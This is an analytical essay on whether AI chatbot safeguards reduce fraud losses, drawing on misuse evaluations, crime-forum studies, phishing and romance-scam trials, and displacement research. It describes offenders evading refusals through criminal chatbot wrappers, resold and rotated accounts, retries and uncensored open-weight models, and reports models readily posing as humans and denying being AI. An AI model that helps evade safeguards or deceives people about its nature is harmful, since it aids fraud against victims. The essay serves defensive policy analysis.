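Mai and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested 14 language models on romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation. They wrote three versions of each crime, for a lone offender with little technical skill, a lone offender who can program and an organised group. Police and policy experts checked that the requests resembled what real criminals would want.

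Each simulated conversation had 12 prompts, two for each of six stages: planning, researching the target, faking an identity, deceiving the target, avoiding detection and scaling up. The second prompt at each stage asked for more detail. The user stated a criminal purpose openly in one set of conversations and hid it in the other. The team ran 1,674 of these conversations, varying the crime, offender, model and settings. That made 20,088 evaluations, and the team repeated each one five times.

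The researchers and their law-enforcement partners wrote two six-point scales for scoring the answers. One measures actionability, or how ready the material is for use in a crime. The other measures how much the answer adds to what an offender could find with a web search.

| Score | Actionability | Share of answers | Information | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic remarks | 88.5% | Refusal or what a basic search would find | 67.5% |
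| 3 | Working draft that needs refinement | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready-to-use material or, at 5 and 6, a tool that carries out tasks | 5.6% | Detailed guidance with troubleshooting or, at 5 and 6, rare insights and predictions | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models give fraudsters relatively little help unless the fraudsters work hard to get round the safeguards. That conclusion depends on how much help one counts as useful. Nearly a third of the answers scored 3 or more for information, a score that means the model did better than manual research. A working draft could also be enough for a scam compound, which has plenty of staff to refine it.

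Two of the 14 models were "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, trained further to remove their refusals. Their answers scored 4 or more for actionability 22.5% of the time. Some of their safety training remained, though. One supplied backstories for a romance scammer's dating profile and added that "the key to creating a believable profile is to be authentic and honest".

The overall 5.6% rate includes the two uncensored models. If every model setting got the same number of tests, the rate for the other 12 models was about 4.4%, and the uncensored two supplied about a fifteenth of all answers but only about a quarter of the ready-to-use ones. That share is hard to reconcile with the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the research, which attributes the high-scoring answers almost entirely to open-weight models with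 weakened or removed guardrails. Either the unmodified open-weight models also gave high-scoring answers often, or the summary overstates the role of the modified ones.

The drop in ready-to-use help from 22.5% to 4.4%, or about 80%, does not isolate the effect of safeguards, because the uncensored models were small ones from Meta and Mistral and most of the others were larger commercial systems. A fair test would compare the same model with and without its safeguards. Without safeguards, a leading model might write much better scam material than a small one, in which case its safeguards withhold more than this comparison suggests.

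The gap was also much narrower for information: 10.7% of the uncensored models' answers scored 4 or more, compared with 7.5% overall. When the user hid the criminal purpose, Mistral Medium, an unmodified commercial model, had a higher average information score (3.11) than the uncensored Llama model (2.85). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (1.77). So b can differ greatly between two companies that both say they have safeguards.

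Hiding the purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information. The difference was greatest for identity theft, where the prompts were more technical and the models refused nearly everything if the user admitted to a crime. It was smaller for romance scams and executive impersonation, and Mai and colleagues suggest this is because legitimate and harmful requests are harder to tell apart when they concern how to deal with people. The choice of model mattered about 14 times as much as whether the user was a novice or part of an organised group, which made hardly any difference.

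### How much weight the scores can bear

Five runs of 20,088 evaluations produce about 100,000 answers, too many for experts to read, so the team used another language model, GPT-4.1, to grade them. They checked its grades on a sample that experts had also scored, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On actionability, GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts was 0.72, compared with 0.85 among the experts themselves. On information, it was 0.79, about the same as the 0.76 among the experts. In the paper's limitations section, however, the team describes the agreement on information as the weaker of the two, which contradicts these figures.

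Grading errors matter most for the rare high scores. If GPT-4.1 wrongly gave a 4 to 2% of all answers, those errors would account for more than a third of the 5.6%. It could also have missed some useful answers, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The comparison with a web search is even less certain, because nobody ran the searches and experts instead judged what they would have found.

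The researchers used the same prompts regardless of how the model replied, whereas a real offender who meets a refusal can try something else. They also noticed that one model refused a request in one run and gave technical details in another. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of producing usable material, an offender who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting some. A refusal rate of 95% would then correspond to a much lower b, because one good script can be used for thousands of messages.

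Mai and colleagues tried only low-effort ways to get around the safeguards, and they expect that skilled attackers would get more help. They tested only text, but they note that much reported AI-related fraud involves synthetic images and video. A cloned voice or a live fake face could help a scammer even if every chatbot refused to write the script.

The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026. Anthropic released the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. Very few answers scored 5 or 6, which the team attributed to models not yet being able to carry out such tasks on their own. That explanation is out of date, because in April 2026 the dating-app studio that Anthropic investigated had thousands of Claude-run personas chatting with real people. Newer models might give criminals more help because they can do more, or less because developers have trained them better.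 In the tests, larger and newer models showed no clear tendency to score higher, but among the six that could reason at length before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more help.

Most importantly, the tests measure requests that established scammers may rarely need to make. The scam-compound workers who used ChatGPT to polish and translate messages already had the criminal know-how. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues about the compound's training, "They had scripted dialogues for us, so we just had to copy and paste". A model could score a perfect 1 on all the institute's criminal requests and still give this worker all the help the job required.

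### What offenders write about refusals

Researchers can read offenders' own conversations instead of guessing what they want. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark-web crime forums for AI-related words. The team, from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 10, 2025.

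Two researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads by hand. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from groups of threads that software had sorted by topic. A language model picked the remaining 2,603 because they seemed to concern AI-assisted coding, but about a fifth of those were irrelevant. The researchers also found that the model's picks were misleading on their own, because the random samples contained many more common uses of AI that they hadn't told the model to look for. The sample is weaker evidence about fraud than its size suggests, since about four-fifths of it came from the search for coding. One researcher partly made up for this by reading more than 20,000 further discussions.

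AI helped most in schemes that were already heavily automated and earned very little per attempt. Forum members used it to fill junk websites that earn advertising money, run social media bots and produce e-books to sell. It also helped them disguise automated accounts as human ones so platforms wouldn't detect them. Chatbots were useful for coding, but mainly to members who could already code, and beginners got more from the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums.

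Some fraudsters on the forums used AI to deceive people. Members discussed romance scams and the sale of fake sexual chats, and one described keeping a deepfake "model face", answering customers with a cloned voice and occasionally appearing on a live video call. But another bet that 4,995 of 5,000 people who tried to copy a scheme with an AI-generated influencer would fail. Several thought AI was hurting their business, because lonely people were turning to companion chatbots and potential victims had become more suspicious of automated messages. If they are right, AI could reduce some romance fraud even without safeguards, and an analyst who saw only that fraud had fallen might wrongly credit AI refusals.

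The forums offer the best evidence that refusals are a nuisance to real offenders. Members reported early successes in getting round safeguards, but after late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many thought the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had lighter guardrails than American ones. In 2026 the workarounds they shared became more elaborate. Members also traded chatbot accounts and asked how to evade bans, so account closures were evidently a nuisance too.

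Hughes and colleagues argue that even safeguards people can bypass add enough cost and trouble to stop many offenders from working at scale. They suggest measuring this effect through the prices sellers charge. One seller in their data charged $1 for an AI-made nude image of a real person. If anyone could make such images with a mainstream model, nobody would need to pay, so a rising price could be a sign that safeguards are getting stronger. The same measure might work for scam scripts or unbanned chatbot accounts, though prices also move with demand and the cost of computing.

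Complaints are still weak evidence of how much help offenders lose. Someone who finds a reliable way past a refusal has good reason to keep quiet, since publicity would help the developer block it. Hughes and colleagues accept that successful users may not post, but reply that sellers on these forums have every incentive to boast, and that the forums would be full of guides and products if AI were transforming the business. This argument is fair for tools that people sell to one another, but less convincing for a scammer who uses a chatbot to write better English, because there is nothing to sell.

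The study also covers the wrong people for estimating b in money. It draws on forums that anyone can join, and the researchers say it gives little direct insight into corporate and consumer fraud, which they think is confined to more professional groups. Scam compounds are such groups. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI were using ChatGPT daily while forum members were complaining about refusals. These accounts can both be true, since the forum members wanted criminal tools and the compound workers wanted help with pleasant conversation. But the compounds take far more from each victim, so their workers' experience should count for much more in b.

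### "Don't panic yet"

The University of Edinburgh's press release about the forum study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, states that guardrails on the main chatbots are significantly reducing harm. The researchers did not measure victims or losses, so the study supports only a narrower claim, that guardrails make AI more troublesome for offenders to use.

The researchers later extended the data by seven months, to July 10, 2026. This added 77,395 threads to the 97,895 from the previous three years, for a total of 175,290. Some of that growth may come from the search terms, which include common words such as "model" and "prompt". The researchers read 575 threads closely and confirmed that forum members had taken up AI coding tools in large numbers since January, though beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of them.

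In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted hacking since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency regarded the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.

This agrees with the forum study's view that AI would intensify existing crime rather than create new forms of it. It fits badly with the claim that friction keeps offenders from scaling up, because cheaper and more persistent attacks are a form of scaling up. The resale of accounts, already seen on the forums, also shows how a ban can cost an offender a little money without denying them any help. The agency's warning concerns hacking, so it doesn't show that b for fraud has fallen. But "don't panic yet" was based on data that ended in July,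 so it would be unwise to rely on it in December.

### Experiments on people

Even if a safeguard denies criminals help, the effect on victims depends on how much that help would have improved the fraud. The phishing experiments on 101 and 7,700 people suggested that AI improves a lot on a generic email but only a little on an expert's. Two more recent trials studied groups and methods closer to those involved in costly fraud.

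Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails over a few days. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study. With so few people, the true rate for a group like this could plausibly be between about 6% and 18%.

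The trial had no comparison group. Nobody received an email written by a human scammer, so the 11% can't show whether AI made the emails more effective or how many people a refusal would have protected. Blocking the AI would have protected about nine of the 108 people if a standard scam email had fooled 3%, but none if it had also fooled 11%.

The researchers sent too few emails from each model to rank the models by click rate. Emails from Meta's models got 8 clicks out of 91, Grok's got 3 out of 83 and Claude's got 1 out of 22, while the 40 from DeepSeek and 33 from GPT got none. A model with no clicks from 33 emails could still have a true click rate close to 10%. These figures also can't show which model has the best safeguards, because the researchers sent only emails that a model had agreed to write.

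Clicking is a mild form of being deceived, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual. Real scams also face other obstacles. One participant who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers about a recent real phishing scam that would have succeeded if the bank hadn't declined the payment.

The romance-scam trial by Gressel and colleagues has a comparison group, since each of its 22 volunteers chatted with both an AI agent and a human operator. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about 10 people) to install an app and the humans persuaded 18% (about 4), a difference of only about six people. Participants also gave the AI higher scores on a standard measure of emotional trust. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007).

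This trial shows more directly than the institute's tests what a scammer might gain from a model that detects nothing wrong. The agent had to be friendly and attentive and to text like a human, none of which is criminal in itself. A rule that the model must admit to being an AI could have spoiled the deception, but the researchers found that models from all the major vendors readily posed as humans and denied being AI, even when asked directly. At least in 2025, then, b was close to zero for a scammer who wanted a chatbot to befriend someone.

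The comparison with human operators still doesn't show a safeguard's effect, because the AI had already agreed to help in both of these trials. Measuring that effect would require one group of operators working with a safeguarded model, a second with the same model without safeguards, and a third with no AI. If participants trusted the first two groups equally, the safeguard would have denied the operators nothing of value.

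### From blocked answers to prevented losses

The evidence is good enough to rule out the extremes. Safeguards are not useless, because some models refuse nearly all openly criminal requests and forum members complain about it. Nor can b be close to 100%, because AI-run conversation gets through so easily. Where b lies between those limits depends on how much money each kind of offender takes, and a count of refusals can be badly misleading about that. Here is an invented example:

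| Offenders | Share of requests | Share of losses | Share of help blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners who ask for scam material openly | 90% | 20% | 80% |
| Organised gangs who ask for edits, translations and replies | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| All offenders, weighted by requests | | | 72.5% |
| All offenders, weighted by losses | | | 20% |

The developer in this example could truthfully report that it blocks nearly three-quarters of criminal requests, but b would be only 20%. Improving its refusals until beginners got no help would raise b by just 4 percentage points, while learning to recognise half of the gangs' requests would raise it by 36. This is a reason to expect more from monitoring whole accounts than from refusing single messages.

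Knowing b exactly would not be enough to calculate the loss prevented, because the other terms would still be unknown. Suppose that offenders use AI in half of all fraud by value (a = 50%), that they would use a safeguarded model for 60% of that fraud (m = 60%), and that b is 20%. The safeguard then denies help in frauds worth 6% of L, the total that victims would lose without the safeguard. If 90% of that 6% is lost anyway, because the offenders use old scripts, hired workers or another model, the safeguard prevents 0.6% of L. If only half is lost anyway, it prevents 3%. The institute's tests would produce the same scores in both cases, because they end when the model answers.

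## Do blocked criminals switch to other tools?

Offenders who lose access to one AI model have many alternatives, and their own discussions show that they try several. But nobody has measured s, the share of the blocked loss that happens anyway. Studies of other kinds of crime prevention suggest that offenders rarely replace everything they lose, though switching chatbots is much easier than most of the changes offenders faced in those studies.

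Suppose a company bans a man who has been using its chatbot to write to romance-scam targets. He has six main options:

| Route | What it costs the offender | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|
| A rival company's model | A new sign-up, and perhaps a weaker or stricter model | His account goes quiet |
| An open-weight model | Computing power, some skill and often poorer answers | His account goes quiet |
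| Resold access | The price, and the risk of being cheated or banned again | Activity on an account that looks unconnected to him |
| A chatbot sold to criminals | A fee, and the risk that the seller keeps his chats | Requests from the seller, if the service runs on the company's model |
| People or old scripts | Wages, training or time | His account goes quiet |
| Giving up | The income from the fraud | His account goes quiet |

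The company sees the same thing in four of the six cases, so its records can't show whether the ban ended a fraud or just moved it elsewhere.

### Rival and open-weight models

Criminals discuss several companies' models side by side. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports on a study of 163 threads from 21 cybercrime forums between January and July 2025. Of the threads that mentioned legal AI products, 52.5% mentioned ChatGPT, 27.9% DeepSeek, 19.7% Claude and 18.0% Grok. These shares total 118%, so some threads mentioned more than one model. Some of the discussion was about which models were more permissive, so a forum member whose request is refused can find advice on which model to try next. The figures don't show how many people took that advice or whether it worked. Some offenders also rule out certain substitutes, as the scam compounds did with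 Chinese models.

Open-weight models are harder to take away from criminals because copies survive when a website deletes the original. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 versions with their refusals removed, which other people had repackaged an average of 2.4 times each.

Hughes and colleagues report that as forum members found it harder to get round the safeguards on mainstream chatbots, they began sharing ways to get round the safeguards on offline models. A downloaded model doesn't change, so a method that works on it keeps working. But for a long time offline models were a poor replacement, because they were slower, generally much less useful, and needed a lot of computing power.

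By late 2026, open models were good enough for some hackers. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which involved both open models and resold access to commercial ones. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that attackers were managing with older open models whose safeguards were easy to overcome (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). If the model refused, they could start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent with very simple instructions found and exploited a weakness after 90 minutes.

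The hackers did not need the best model for this work. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC credited the AI agents with searching exhaustively for known weaknesses. Withholding a developer's strongest model from such attackers may therefore hinder them very little.

The NCSC's account is evidence that substitutes exist, but not that safeguards pushed anyone towards them. The attackers may have chosen open models for their low price, without trying a mainstream chatbot. Neither news report gives figures for how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

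A weak model is also more useful for hacking than for fraud, because a hacker's software can try one weakness after another and usually detect at once whether an attempt has failed. A romance scammer who sends a clumsy message may lose a target after weeks of work, and may never find out why.

### Resold access and criminal chatbots

Bans are only one reason people trade chatbot accounts on the forums. Hughes and colleagues found that many buyers had hit their usage limits and wanted a cheap premium account. Listings in the study that Help Net Security described included stolen or resold accounts with active paid subscriptions. The size of the trade therefore doesn't measure how many offenders developers have banned.

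A buyer of resold access is usually back on a model the developer controls. The purchase gets around the ban and any identity check, but the model's trained refusals still apply, and so do the filters if the developer uses them on that kind of account. The purchase weakens monitoring most, because the new account has no suspicious history. Forum members also advised one another to rotate accounts, which would spread one person's activity over several short records.

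Many of the chatbots sold specifically to criminals were mainstream models behind a new interface, with a prompt meant to bypass the model's safeguards. Fifty of the 163 threads concerned selling, requesting or reviewing such products. Services were short-lived, customers argued about quality, and buyers worried that sellers were recording their chats or hiding ways to steal from them.

Hughes and colleagues found little sign that customers benefited from these services. Most discussion was requests for free access and speculation about what the tools might do. After one well-known service closed, people claiming to be its developers said that users could have got the same or better results by bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards themselves. Interest in such products has fallen since early 2024, and forum members now mostly discuss how to bypass the safeguards on mainstream models.

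The number of services also overstates the number of alternatives. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, who examined 212 services and found that they depended on only eight underlying systems. If that is still true, one developer could disable dozens of criminal products at once by improving a safeguard, and their customers would have to look elsewhere. Services that run on open-weight models would not be affected.

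Advertisements are a poor guide to how many criminals use these products. Benoît Dupont, a criminologist who co-wrote the study of 163 threads, suggests tracking the share of criminal products that sellers describe as AI-powered, because sellers have no reason to hide a selling point. But he adds that "advertising does not mean adoption". Sellers may also advertise a product as AI-powered when it barely uses AI.

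### People, old scripts and giving up

Many fraudsters can work without AI, as they did until recently. Ready-made scripts, website templates and packs of photographs still circulate on fraud forums. An offender who loses access to a chatbot can go back to using these, though their scams will probably take longer and vary less.

Much of the work of fraud may not involve AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examines nearly 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a darknet forum, and sorts the communities into six stages, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. Members often discussed generative AI in communities for sharing knowledge and techniques, but the communities concerned with operations had hardly taken it up. Most users (71.6%) posted about only one stage, which suggests that many are specialists.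 A safeguard that took chatbots away from everyone on the forum might therefore have little effect on people who discuss laundering.

Criminals may still use AI without posting about it. A launderer who asks a chatbot to draft an email to a bank has little reason to mention it. Dread's users also discuss stolen cards and forged documents more than long romance scams, where fluent conversation matters most.

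Criminals who can't use a model to hold conversations can hire people instead. This is the obvious replacement, and scam compounds already found it cheaper than automated access to a model. Some forum members who trade in sexual chats think real people are now worth more because customers are tired of chatbots. One advised a seller who worked with a real woman to stress that she was real and raise the price. Customers who complained could pay less to talk to hired chat workers.

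Criminals who are blocked from using AI might use people instead. For example, a scam compound that can't automate its conversations might want more trafficked workers. There is no direct evidence that safeguards have had this effect, but fraud statistics that count only scam victims' losses would miss the harm to those workers.

Evidence is scarcest on criminals who give up, because someone who abandons a scheme after a few refusals stops posting and never appears in a police file. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, reports that casual offenders are more likely than career criminals to stop when prevention blocks them. This suggests that a curious beginner is more likely to give up than a scam compound, but the beginner probably also takes much less money from victims.

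### Why switching is seldom all or nothing

An offender who switches tools may still earn less than before. The new tool may cost more, work less well, require skills the offender lacks, or take time to set up. Any of these can reduce victims' losses even if the fraud continues.

Extra cost matters most to schemes with small profits. Some of the AI-assisted schemes that Hughes and colleagues describe earn only a few hundred dollars a week. If switching tools costs an extra $100 a week, a scheme that makes $300 loses a third of its profit, and its owner may stop. A gang that takes $100,000 from one victim would hardly notice the same $100. Lack of skill is also less of an obstacle to a gang, because one competent member can set up a model for everyone.

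Delaying offenders reduces fraud for as long as the delay lasts. An offender who is banned once and needs a month to find a replacement loses a month's income. One who is banned every month and needs three days to recover each time loses about a tenth of their working time. But an offender who keeps spare accounts may lose only a few minutes. A study that covers only the weeks after a ban could make a temporary pause look like a lasting reduction.

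Because switching can be partial, a large fall in misuse at one company can go with a small fall in total harm. Imagine 100 gangs that all use the same company's chatbot and take $1 million each a year. The company improves its monitoring and drives out 60 of them:

| What the gangs do | Gangs | Takings per gang | Total takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, undetected | 40 | $1.0m | $40m |
| Move to a rival model that works as well | 30 | $1.0m | $30m |
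| Move to a weaker open-weight model | 20 | $0.8m | $16m |
| Give up | 10 | $0 | $0 |
| All gangs | 100 | | $86m |

Fraud involving the company's model falls by 60%, from $100 million to $40 million, but victims' total losses fall by only 14%. Victims still lose $46 million of the $60 million that the departing gangs used to take, so s is 77%. If all 60 gangs had found an equally effective model, total losses would not have changed, but the company could truthfully report a 60% fall in fraud on its service.

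Losses could even rise if the substitute removed a limit on the gangs' activity. A gang that runs its own model faces no bans or usage caps and might send more messages. It would also leave fewer traces. Hughes and colleagues point out that police could observe offenders on mainstream chatbots, but not on a model running on a private computer. Driving offenders off a monitored service may therefore deprive investigators of evidence as well as deny the offenders help.

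### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists have studied a similar problem, which they call displacement, for decades. When police or householders make one place harder to burgle, burglars may go to the next street, change their methods or take up another crime. But these measures can also reduce crime outside the protected area, perhaps because burglars don't know where the protection ends. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

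Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a measure called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which they developed to find out whether burglary had moved. It compares a protected group, A, with a group to which crime might move, B. A control group, C, which neither the protection nor any displacement should affect, shows the general trend. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after,

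WDQ = [(B₁ ÷ C₁) − (B₀ ÷ C₀)] ÷ [(A₁ ÷ C₁) − (A₀ ÷ C₀)]

The bottom half is the change in the protected group relative to the control. The top half is the corresponding change in the group where crime might have gone. Suppose crimes in A fall from 100 to 60, crimes in B rise from 100 to 115, and crimes in C stay at 1,000. Then

WDQ = (0.115 − 0.100) ÷ (0.060 − 0.100) = 0.015 ÷ (−0.040) = −0.375

The minus sign indicates displacement, and the size is the share of the benefit that displacement cancelled, 37.5%. Group A had 40 fewer crimes and group B had 15 more, so the net reduction was 25.

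A WDQ of −1 means that displacement cancelled the whole benefit, and a WDQ below −1 means that the measure made things worse overall. A positive WDQ means that crime fell in B too. These interpretations hold only if crime in A fell relative to the control. Otherwise, there was no benefit to displace, and the sign of the WDQ can be misleading.

The control can change the result a great deal. If crimes in C had risen from 1,000 to 1,100, the same counts in A and B would give a WDQ of −0.1. With this general 10% rise, A and B would each have reached 110 crimes without the measure. Only five of B's 15 extra crimes might then be displacement, and the measure would have prevented 50 crimes in A instead of 40. Subtracting the five from the 50 gives a net reduction of 45. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends calculating this net figure, which Bowers and Johnson call the total net effect,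 alongside the quotient.

In principle, the same calculation would work for AI safeguards. The protected group is usually an area, but the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that it can also be a system or a group of facilities. A could be the money lost to fraud involving one company's model, and B could be the money lost to fraud by every other means available to the same offenders. In the example of the 100 gangs, A falls by $60 million and B rises by $46 million. If the control doesn't change, the WDQ is −s, or −0.77.

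In practice, nobody has the figures for A or B. The FBI's AI tag doesn't separate one company's model from another's, so both would be in the same total. If a scam compound replaced its chatbot with workers, its fraud would drop out of the tagged figures. A reader might then see a fall in AI-assisted fraud, even if victims lost as much as before.

Group B would also be enormous. Burglary researchers can look for displacement in a few nearby streets, where 15 extra crimes might stand out. The $46 million that moved in the example is about 0.2% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, far too little to notice in the annual total. Finding a control group is just as hard. Scammers can move between romance, investment and job scams, so displacement could affect the frauds meant to show the general trend.

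### How often other crime moves

In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention, which contained 572 separate checks for displacement or diffusion. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the size of the effects, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented.

This is good evidence against the assumption that criminals always find another way. But the 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved, so it can't serve as an estimate of s. Almost half the checks looked for crime moving to another place, which has no real equivalent when an offender changes chatbots. The nearest equivalent is a change of tactics, which researchers looked for 49 times and found 11 times (22%).

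Most of the reasons for low displacement apply only weakly to AI. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, criminals are more likely to switch when they are after money and when the alternative is familiar and close at hand. Fraudsters want money, and most chatbots work similarly. A burglar has to learn the layout and risks of a new neighbourhood, but a chatbot user can paste the same message into another chatbot within minutes.

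The center also warns that researchers may miss displacement to offences that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. If some burglars and thieves in the older studies had moved into online scams, the evaluators would probably not have known.

Fraudsters who lose one way of making money don't always replace it with another. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, cheque fraud fell greatly, and researchers found no evidence that offenders had shifted to any of a range of other crimes. But an AI safeguard is easier to get round than the Swedish procedure was, because a scammer can often persuade a victim without a chatbot, whereas a forger had to get past the identity check to cash a cheque.

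AI safeguards could also produce a diffusion of benefits. Help Net Security reports that forum members treat their prompts and chat histories as sensitive data that companies can monitor. If news of a ban at one company made them afraid to use its rivals, misuse would also fall at companies that had changed nothing, though nobody has measured this effect.

### Chip cards, OxyContin and scam advertisements

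Payment card fraud did move when banks made one type harder. UK banks introduced cards with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s, which made it harder to use a stolen or copied card in a British shop. Fraud in those shops fell, but criminals made more use of stolen card details online, by phone and by post, where nobody checked the chip. They also used copied magnetic stripes in countries that did not yet use chip readers. Online shopping was growing at the same time, so some of the rise in online card fraud would have happened anyway.

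The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Banks introduced the chips together and covered most of the country's cards, but an AI company's safeguard covers only its own models, so an offender can switch to another company's model and commit the same type of fraud. Banks also recorded fraud both in shops and online, so they could see one fall as the other rose. No organisation keeps equivalent records of fraud by AI model.

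A study of the painkiller OxyContin shows that blocking one product can lead people to a more harmful substitute. In 2010 the manufacturer replaced the pills with a version that was harder to crush or dissolve, to stop people snorting or injecting them. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares US states with different rates of OxyContin misuse before the change. Heroin deaths afterwards rose more in the states where misuse had been higher, and the paper attributes a substantial share of the national rise in heroin deaths to the new pills. The change would have looked like a success in statistics that covered only OxyContin misuse.

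Addiction made it hard for people to stop using opioids, but scammers can abandon a scheme when it stops making money. Heroin was also more dangerous than the pills it replaced, while a blocked scammer will often have to settle for a less capable model than their first choice. Displacement could still cancel much of a safeguard's benefit, but it seems less likely to leave victims worse off than they would be without the safeguard.

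Scam advertising is closer to the AI case, because a technology company controls who gets access. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal Meta documents, that scam ads in Taiwan fell sharply after the government required the company to verify advertisers. But some of the ads blocked in Taiwan reached people in other countries instead. Taiwan's figures alone would not have shown this harm to users elsewhere.

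Chatbot safeguards usually apply in many countries at once, so a refused scammer has more to gain from switching to another company's model than from targeting victims in another country. Meta could track the blocked advertising because it stayed on Meta's platforms, but OpenAI can't track a scammer who leaves ChatGPT for a rival.

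## Could a comparison reveal what would have happened without the safeguard?

Researchers can't observe what victims would have lost without a safeguard, but they can sometimes estimate it from losses in a place, a period or a type of fraud that the safeguard didn't affect. This is difficult for AI safeguards, mainly because their effect is probably much smaller than the ordinary year-to-year changes in fraud.

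### How large an effect to expect

The equation for the loss prevented gives a rough idea of the size. For L, take the $20.9 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. (Strictly, L is what they would have lost without safeguards, but the difference is too small to matter here.) For a, take the 12% of scams in which victims told Gallup that AI was involved. The other three values are guesses: offenders would use a safeguarded model for half of the AI-assisted loss, safeguards deny them the help in 30% of that, and half of the blocked loss happens anyway. Then

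$20.9 billion × 0.12 × 0.50 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.50) ≈ $188 million

This is a lot of money to the people who keep it, but it is only 0.9% of the total, or a little over three days of reported losses. Reported losses rose by 26% in 2025 and, under these assumptions, would have risen by 27% without any safeguards.

Nobody could pick out a difference of one point, because growth varies so much. The FBI's totals rose by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Three years are too few for a precise threshold, but safeguards would probably have to prevent around a tenth of all losses before a year looked unusual. Here is how the result changes with other assumptions, none of which is an estimate:

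| Assumptions | a | m | b | s | Share of losses prevented | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 0.9% | $188m |
| Most blocked losses happen anyway | 12% | 50% | 30% | 90% | 0.2% | $38m |
| Half of losses are AI-assisted | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 3.8% | $784m |
| The same, with stronger safeguards | 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 7.5% | $1.6bn |
| The same, with few good substitutes | 50% | 50% | 60% | 20% | 12% | $2.5bn |

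Only the last row passes a tenth, and it needs three favourable assumptions at once.

The table also compares today's safeguards with none, but most practical questions are about a single improvement. If every developer raised b from 30% to 35% in the starting case, victims would keep another $31 million. If only one developer did so, and its models accounted for a third of the safeguarded use, victims would keep about $10 million more, which is roughly the amount of losses reported every four hours.

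An analyst can look for a larger effect in a narrower category, such as romance fraud, to which victims reported losing $929 million in 2025. If a and m were both 80% there, and b and s kept their starting values, safeguards would prevent 9.6% of the losses, which might be visible. But b's starting value of 30% is probably far too high for scammers who mostly want friendly conversation, so safeguards may have the least effect on the frauds that depend most on chatbots. If b were 5%, safeguards would prevent only 1.6% of the losses.

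### Would a better total help?

In *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, tried to establish how much cybercrime costs the world so that others could judge how much AI adds. They reviewed 27 estimates, taking seven directly from the original sources and calculating the other 20 from the sources' data.

Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, covering both hacking and online fraud. Individuals' losses make up about $200 billion, businesses' losses and repair costs another $200 billion, and spending on defence $100 billion. The 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that the data are too incomplete to directly detect incremental increases caused by AI. A 20% rise would add $100 billion, enough to reach a danger threshold that some AI companies have used, but the total would still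 be well inside the interval.

Changing a single input can greatly alter such totals. The estimate of individuals' losses comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 US adults, which covered six crimes. To allow for other crimes, Lukosiute and colleagues divide by the share of cybercrime that those six represent. Their table gives this share as 14%, but the formula beside it uses 30%. With 14%, individuals' losses come to about $440 billion instead of roughly $200 billion.

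A wide interval around the total doesn't by itself hide changes, because a constant proportional error cancels out when years are compared, as it does with a steady reporting rate. But the error here would change. The researchers themselves report that the six crimes' share fell from 30% in 2019 to 14% in 2024, as cryptocurrency and investment fraud grew. Anyone who repeated the survey and kept the old share would have missed much of that growth. GovAI's conclusion therefore applies to safeguards too, since a 1% reduction is no easier to detect than a 1% increase.

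### Before and after

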